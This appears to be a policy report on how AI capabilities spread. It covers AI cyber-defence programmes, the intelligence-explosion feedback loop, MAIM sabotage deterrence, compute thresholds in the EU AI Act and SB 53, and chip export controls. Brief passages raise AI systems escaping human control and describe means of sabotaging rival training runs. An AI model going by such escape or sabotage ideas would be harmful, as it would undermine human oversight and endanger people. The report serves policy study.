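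The most critical assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes and calls the record damning. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so outsiders cannot tell how much the project achieved overall.

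VulnCheck's criticism of the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. Since October, open-source projects have been able to ask Anthropic for automated scans. Cornelißen says nearly 5,000 of the resulting reports went to maintainers unchecked, at the projects' own request. VulnCheck says that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because they did not describe a vulnerability. Every rejected report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

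VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is equally consistent with defenders having succeeded, since a flaw they repair before attackers learn of it may never be exploited. As Cornelißen notes, VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and advertises its products alongside the analysis. This may explain the tone, but it does not make the counts wrong.

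### Daybreak and the choice of defenders

OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. In *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, Turner (2026) says it builds on the company's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users access to certain advanced models. The company promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and others who could not easily pay.

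OpenAI also tries to reduce the work it gives maintainers. In a part of Daybreak called Patch the Planet, the security firm Trail of Bits checks the models' findings, and patches are developed and tested before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 858 findings in 41 open-source projects, 263 finished patches and 143 that maintainers had accepted, or one accepted patch for every six findings. The comparable figure for Anthropic's open-source work is one patch for every 60 candidates, but OpenAI may count findings more strictly, and it covered far fewer projects. Still, delivering a tested repair with each report seems to help, at least on a small scale.

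Both companies have to decide who counts as a defender. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has written that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Yet OpenAI also vets users of its most capable cyber models. A small hospital without a security team may need help more than a bank does but be less able to pass the vetting.

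One solution is to share a model's results instead of the model itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as IBM and Accenture, which use the models on behalf of their customers without giving them access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar approach, which the company adopted in August. A customer might receive suggested patches but be unable to ask the model for an attack. This lets many more people benefit during the buffer without ending it early. It works less well for defenders who need to attack their own systems to test them, since they need nearly the same abilities as a criminal.

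### Nonproliferation or resilience

People who agree that AI could help terrorists still disagree about what to do with the time before it can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep dangerous models from rogue actors. For them, having little time is a reason to keep rogue actors from ever catching up. Their case is strongest when a weapon could kill millions and no defence can be ready in time. But their controls on chips and models must work for as long as the danger lasts, while equivalent models keep getting cheaper to build.

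Toner supports delay only to gain time, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want much the same thing. When she presses them, they often favour holding back open releases for a year or two, preventing China from stealing American models, and letting defenders adapt first. They may also worry more about AI systems escaping human control than about terrorists. Toner does not think adaptation would work as well against loss of human control, because people have much less experience with it.

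Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. They divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the threat of prison might deter the attacker, updated software might block the attack, and backups might restore the patients' records. Remedies matter most when a buffer is too short, because they can help a hospital recover from an attack it failed to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to limits on what developers build and release, so a society that adapts too slowly still has a reason to use such limits.

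Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want. Voluntary tests before a model's release are low on their scale and could give defenders more time. A lasting ban on dangerous capabilities would be near the top, since it would require control over open-weight models and perhaps published research.

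An episode in June 2026 had all three features. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch the models off for all its customers to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the government restored access about two weeks later. Mythos Preview was not affected, but anyone who had begun using the newer models for defence lost access to them, which shows that a restriction meant to protect the buffer can also waste part of it.

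Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than any human at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. This precedent is encouraging, but the older tools mostly showed where a program fails. Mythos Preview can also write the attack, which used to require an expert.

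They concede that the transition will be rough. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and an attacker can use a new model at once, without an organisation's slow process for adopting new technology. They call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to fund similar work in these places and to pay people who report flaws, not only those in technology companies' products. The backlog of open-source patches supports their view, because much of the remaining work needs paid staff more than a better model.

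Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a short buffer is a reason to build defences sooner. If secrecy and controls gain only a few months, a government that relied on them would be unprepared when somebody found a cheaper way to train models. They admit that the United States has been bad at building defences, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They expect governments that keep neglecting this work to end up with harsher and less effective restrictions.

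Toner doesn't promise that her strategy would be enough either. If AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, she would not be optimistic, and even a single buffer might be too short to prevent enormous damage. She also imagines someone discovering a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would have no warning, and holding back the next model would not help, because attackers would already have the weights.

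## When AI research itself is automated

In biology and cyberattacks, the first actor to cross a threshold is the only one with the capability for a while, but its lead stays the same size. In AI research, the first actor to build a model that can do the work of AI researchers might turn a small lead into a large one, because the model can help build its own successor.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop begins when a company's models can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments and training the next model. The company runs many copies of them on the chips it already has. The copies find more efficient methods, so the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones, which then look for further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call it a "software intelligence explosion" when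 progress keeps getting faster without any new hardware.

The loop can also slow down, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Slowing case: papers needed | Months taken | Accelerating case: papers needed | Months taken |
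|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling of the number of researchers takes three times as many papers as the one before, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers, the researchers finish it in less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Real progress would reach physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the first models that can automate research.

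### The returns parameter

The difference between the two cases depends on a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software quality here means how much research the same chips can do, whether through more copies or better ones. If S is software quality and E is all the research effort so far, then

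S ∝ Eʳ

For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Twice as many researchers are at work after each doubling, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is exactly 1, this factor is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. The slowing case in the table corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

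Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same improvement takes less than 11 weeks. So even when r is 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last, software at first improves faster than the tenfold a year that was a reasonable working figure for recent progress.

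Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over AI research by comparing past gains in software with the growth in human research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4, because the studies leave out some gains, such as those from post-training. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant, so they consider an explosion plausible but far from certain.

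The Epoch AI newsletter agrees that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some of them assume that efficiency triples each year, and a faster rate would raise r considerably. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower r. The newsletter's author now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold within a year.

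### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If a company doubled the number of its researchers without buying more chips, each would have half as much compute for testing ideas, and progress might speed up by far less than a factor of two.

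Some methods are also worth using only in large training runs, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggested. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was seldom a problem, so its value became clear only later. An automated laboratory without enough compute might likewise discard a good idea because it didn't improve a small model.

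Josephson and his colleagues tested several methods on a reduced version of GPT-2. Three methods that work at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient when combined. They compare this with gains of 10 to 50 times from the Transformer at large scale, and suggest that methods that depend on scale may account for about 99% of past gains. The 99% figure is a rough judgement. The test model had only 165 million parameters, and the experiments left out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred.

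There are several replies to the bottleneck argument. Better methods can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might need few large experiments if they could extrapolate this well, and they could avoid wasting compute on badly designed ones. They could also work on prompts, software tools and short rounds of further training, which need much less compute than training a new model.

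Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders have. This weakens the case for an explosion on very little hardware, but it also means that researchers can learn a lot from runs much smaller than the largest ones.

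A more fundamental reply is that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that use it better. Past data can't show how successful that search would be, because researchers and compute have grown together. A study that tried to estimate how well either can replace the other was inconclusive.

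Training time could also slow the loop. If every new model takes months to train, the AI systems doing the research can't be upgraded every few days. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

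### From a small lead to a large one

If the compute bottleneck is severe, the actor with the most compute will benefit most from automated research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute, a follower has 1, and both have algorithms of quality 1. Their capabilities are 10 and 1. If both then get algorithms of quality 10, the leader's capability rises to 100 but the follower's stays at 1, so the follower would gain nothing even by copying every method the leader discovered.

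If there is no such bottleneck, timing may matter more than hardware. The table, calculated for this report with the formula for r, shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's. In this example, the two actors have equal hardware and learn nothing from each other. The leader automates its research six months before the follower, and the first doubling of software quality takes each of them a month.

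| r | When the follower automates | 6 months later | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 590 | no limit | no limit |

At an r of 0.7, the leader's advantage is greatest when the follower automates its research. The advantage then shrinks, because the follower makes its fast early gains while the leader's progress is slowing. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader improves less and less in six months. At an r of 1.2, the leader's software would become infinitely good about nine months after the leader automated its research. In reality, the software would reach a physical limit or r would fall, and the follower could then start to catch up.

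A software lead can also outweigh a hardware deficit. If the leader has only half as many chips as the follower, each of its doublings takes twice as long. At an r of 1, its software is eight times as good as the follower's when the follower automates, so it can do four times as much research with half the chips. The follower then improves twice as fast and overtakes it four months later. At an r of 3, the leader would reach the formula's limit in about five and a half months, before the follower had automated anything. In this model, an early start is therefore decisive only if r is clearly above 1 or the head start is long.

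The leader might also use its better software to get more hardware. A company with more capable models can earn more, attract more investment and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening to individual firms. This loop is slower than the software loop because building chips and data centres takes time, but it could preserve a lead after easy gains in software run out.

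### Evidence from the laboratories

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling software quality does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also estimate how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models improve.

They measure the models' improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least about 15%. At that rate, research effort would roughly double each time efficiency doubled.

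Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, when models scored some 16 points higher than in early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research also needs inputs other than labour. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

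This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while research inputs still only triple, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to roughly 7% per point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points comes to about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not started yet, but it is not evidence against it starting soon.

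Measures of how much laboratories use AI show a steeper rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and writing more code does not necessarily lead to more progress.

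Even a large gain in coding may not speed up research much. If a quarter of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about a third faster. To double its speed, AI would have to eliminate half of the work, and that half would have to be holding up the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much less steeply. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is only weak evidence about research in general. But it does show that an AI system can find easy improvements cheaply without being able to keep finding harder ones.

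### From a lead to dominance

A 1,000-fold improvement in a company's software would not necessarily give it 1,000 times as much power, because AI may improve much more at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as speeding up code, than at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could transform mathematics and software long before it gave a government much help with running a war.

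The acceleration might also be short. If AI speeds up only the part of training that accounts for half the cost, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. A rival six months behind might then go through the same spurt after the leader's had ended.

Rivals can also shorten the delay by copying methods, as Chinese developers did with reasoning models, or by hiring people who know them. A rival that steals the model's parameters gets the leader's automated researchers at once, although it still needs chips to run them. With equal hardware, a successful theft would remove a 64-fold software advantage in a day, except for any methods and results that the thief had missed.

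An advantage that lasts only a few months can still matter if the leader uses it to stop rivals from catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that automated research could give one state a "strategic monopoly", or complete dominance over the others. They suggest it might do this through, for example, sensors that locate nuclear submarines or a missile defence that prevents an enemy from striking back. They argue that a tenfold acceleration might be enough even without an intelligence explosion, because it would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

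Most such weapons would also take time to build outside a data centre. A model might design a missile defence in an afternoon, but people or machines would have to build, test and deploy it while rivals watched. Cyberweapons avoid this delay, so they are the more plausible route from a short lead to a lasting one. However, an attack that left a rival's nuclear weapons working would carry a great risk of retaliation.

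### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened state to act before its rival has such an advantage, because the state could lose its security whether the rival controlled a vastly superior AI or failed to. The state would sabotage the rival's project, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

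A state would begin with espionage and could then secretly disrupt training, perhaps by damaging data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large projects are hard to protect, because building a data centre underground might take three to five times as long as usual, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond, to place data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

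The threat of sabotage has to be tied to an act that the other side can recognise. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as an example, and expects this stage to last for months. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), this is the latest point at which a state could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a company could move from AI-assisted to fully automated research without any single step that clearly justified an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the sabotage, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to secure those inspections.

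MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and an attack is unlikely to disable every chip. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay. The other side would then have to threaten wider attacks to deter it, which would greatly increase the risk of war.

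This is a serious objection, but a delay can be very useful to a state that only wants to avoid being dominated. Sabotage that delays the leader by six months would cancel a six-month lead. It would do much less to prevent an accident with an uncontrolled AI, because both projects would continue. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and AI progress slowed but didn't stop.

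In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would remain passive while a rival made its AI lead insurmountable. That may well be true, but a state determined to act may still not know when to attack or whether the attack will work.

MIRI would prefer states to intervene earlier, for instance when a country starts making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are much easier to observe than a gradual change in who does the research, though stopping them would also delay the benefits of advanced AI. The approach would work best if compute really is a bottleneck, because a limit on new chips would come too late if a company could start the feedback loop with chips it already owned.

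## Laws and commitments written as fixed levels or as distance from the leader

Anyone who writes a rule about powerful AI has to choose a measure, such as training compute, chip performance, a level of ability or distance from the best model. A good measure tracks the harm the rule is meant to prevent, even as the technology changes. Training gets cheaper every year while the largest runs get bigger, so a measure that tracked the harm when lawmakers chose it may no longer do so a couple of years later.

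### Thresholds in FLOP

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | Main consequence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers must publish reports, and large ones also a safety framework | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

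The European threshold is a proxy for a relative standard. The AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties this risk to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. An unchanged model can therefore stop meeting the definition once others overtake it.

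Article 51 then adds a fixed threshold. Under the text as of 27 July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, in a copy from PPC Land (2025), include both a relative standard and a fixed one. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, then repeat the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption.

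The Act's numerical threshold no longer matches its relative definition. GPT-4 is above the threshold, although many models now outperform it. Kimi K2 Thinking is far more capable than GPT-4 but is below the threshold. Neither meets the relative definition, because neither is now among the most advanced models. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with a pathogen, Kimi deserves at least as much scrutiny as GPT-4. The Act allows corrections in individual cases. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence.

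Article 51 also tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. But the right amendment depends on the aim. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the largest training runs grow by a factor b. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold F₀ must fall after t years to

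F₀ / gᵗ

To keep covering the same part of the frontier, it must rise to

F₀ · bᵗ

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier models. The last column of the table uses a factor of 4.5.

| Years after the choice of 10²⁵ | Same capability, g = 3 | Same capability, g = 10 | Same distance from the frontier |
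|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² | 9.1 × 10²⁶ |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²³ two years later. By then, an official who worries about that capability would want a threshold about 2,000 times lower than an official who worries about the leading companies.

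Lowering the compute threshold would not work well either. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 54 above 10²³. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP covers the few efficient models that match an old frontier model, but also many inefficient ones that are far less capable.

The pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In November 2025, the technology lobby CCIA complained that a package of amendments to the Act had left an "outdated compute threshold" in place (Euronews, 2025).

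LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The amendments became law in July and left the threshold at 10²⁵. A higher threshold would bring the law closer to its own definition, but would make it less useful against dangers that stay the same while training gets cheaper.

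California's SB 53, the text of which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by a fixed level of harm: the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Yet the law applies only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The legislature wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but acknowledged in its findings that models from those companies may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require further legislation.

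However, the law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. If the legislature followed such advice and raised the threshold each year, the law would stop covering older models at about the time when small actors could afford to build equivalents. But the department can only recommend changes, so lawmakers remain free to add a separate rule for small models.

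The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one, because specialised models need much less compute. This matched the danger more closely than a single threshold for all models, but was still far from exact. Even the lower threshold was a thousand times the compute used to train the first AlphaFold. A general chatbot that could talk a novice through laboratory work would have come under the higher threshold, since its training data are mostly ordinary text.

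### How many models each threshold covers

A regulator also needs enough staff for the models above its threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of such models up to 2028. They first project the world's total compute for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold a year) and another analyst's forecast (3.4-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast.

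They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models they release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and most of the rest to models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. A program fills each size class with random models until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table shows the median results.

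| Number of models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total so far | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total so far | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

By the end of 2028, the 90% interval is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The median number of models within tenfold of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025, with an interval of 6 to 35. The first two counts are cumulative and the third covers a single year, so the fair comparison is with the yearly increase in models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which grows from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

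A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the relative count hardly changes. If total training compute is T and the largest run takes a share s of it, the largest run has size s · T. About 0.9 · T goes to models within tenfold of that size, and under the paper's assumptions these average about 0.39 times the largest. Their number is therefore

0.9 · T / (0.39 · s · T) = 2.3 / s

Total compute cancels out, so the workload of a frontier-linked rule depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on how fast it grows. With s at 16%, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the result is about 14 models.

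By the same reasoning, the forecast of how many models will exceed the fixed thresholds is less secure than the forecast of the relative count. If developers use less than 30 to 40% of compute for the models they release, fewer models will exceed the thresholds, but the relative count will stay about the same. Developers now use a great deal of compute for experiments and for running models, so the assumed share may be too high. But the database leaves out models that are not notable, which makes the counts too low.

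Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They don't claim to predict how many models regulators will supervise, because some models above the line will be available only in China, and some companies will come under the rules by modifying someone else's model.

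A frontier-linked threshold suits dangers that come from being ahead, such as one company automating its research before anyone else. It also covers whoever is likely to reach a new dangerous capability first. But it stops covering older models as the leaders advance. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a model at the frontier drops out of the tenfold band after about 18 months. A model that could help someone make a pathogen can still do so after it drops out, and by then cheaper models that the rule never covered can too.

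A developer may also not know in advance whether a planned model will be within a factor of ten of a rival's secret training run. As a remedy, Kumar and Manning describe a regulator using the largest model that exists at the start of each quarter as the reference for that quarter. They do not choose between the two designs, because the choice depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

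A rule could use both fixed levels and distance from the leader. Regulators would use a compute threshold that rises with the frontier to choose models for thorough testing. Once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, fixed duties would apply to every model with that ability, whatever its size. Regulators could not test every small model, but they could start with widely used open-weight ones. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate smaller models, so part of this would need no new law.

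### Export controls and the size of a lead

Export controls on chips are mainly meant to preserve a lead. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above a fixed level of performance.

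A fixed limit on chips serves this aim in a way that a fixed limit on a model's training compute does not. Under the older policy, the best chip China could buy would improve whenever American chips did, so the ratio between them would stay about the same, whereas a fixed limit makes the ratio grow. If chips improve by a factor of 1.65 a year, the rate Kumar and Manning use, the best American chip would be about 4.5 times as good as the best permitted one three years after the two were equal. The gap grows more slowly if Chinese companies make better chips themselves, smuggle them, or rent them abroad.

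The Biden administration's last major measure was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. It limited chip exports to most of the world and required a licence to export the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule on weights did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

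That exemption let the rule adjust as capabilities spread. A foreign government gains little by obtaining a secret model if it can download a better one, so requiring a licence would burden the exporter without protecting a lead. The exemption is also reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the control could no longer keep the ability from anyone. But it works poorly if officials judge models by their average ability, since a closed model that is worse overall could still be much better at breaking into networks.

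Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general model the law regulates. A dangerous answer therefore still counts even if an open-weight model gives it too. California's lawmakers measured harm against a world without foundation models, whereas the Diffusion Framework compared a closed model with the best one already free to download.

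The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework, and later moved back towards the policy Sullivan had rejected. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips. Trump never allowed sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

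Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the rule that followed in January. Officials judge each application separately, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that American customers buy for domestic use. The last condition expresses a relative lead as a ratio. Chinese purchases can grow without limit as long as American purchases grow with them. The condition could therefore preserve an American advantage in the number of chips, but it would not prevent China from reaching any particular capability.

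Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the US government had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts approvals for all buyers at nearly 880,000. Many of these chips never arrived, partly because the Chinese government also restricts imports to encourage use of domestic chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

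Two days later, a new American rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries even when they could not import them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework.

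According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or several linked ones. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, and that existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

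By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. These chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at 40% of their top speed, more than half of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. If frontier runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the same allowance will be about a twentieth as large relative to the frontier in two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the allowance will by then also be enough to train a model that would take 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit therefore suits the aim of keeping China behind, but it cannot keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for long.

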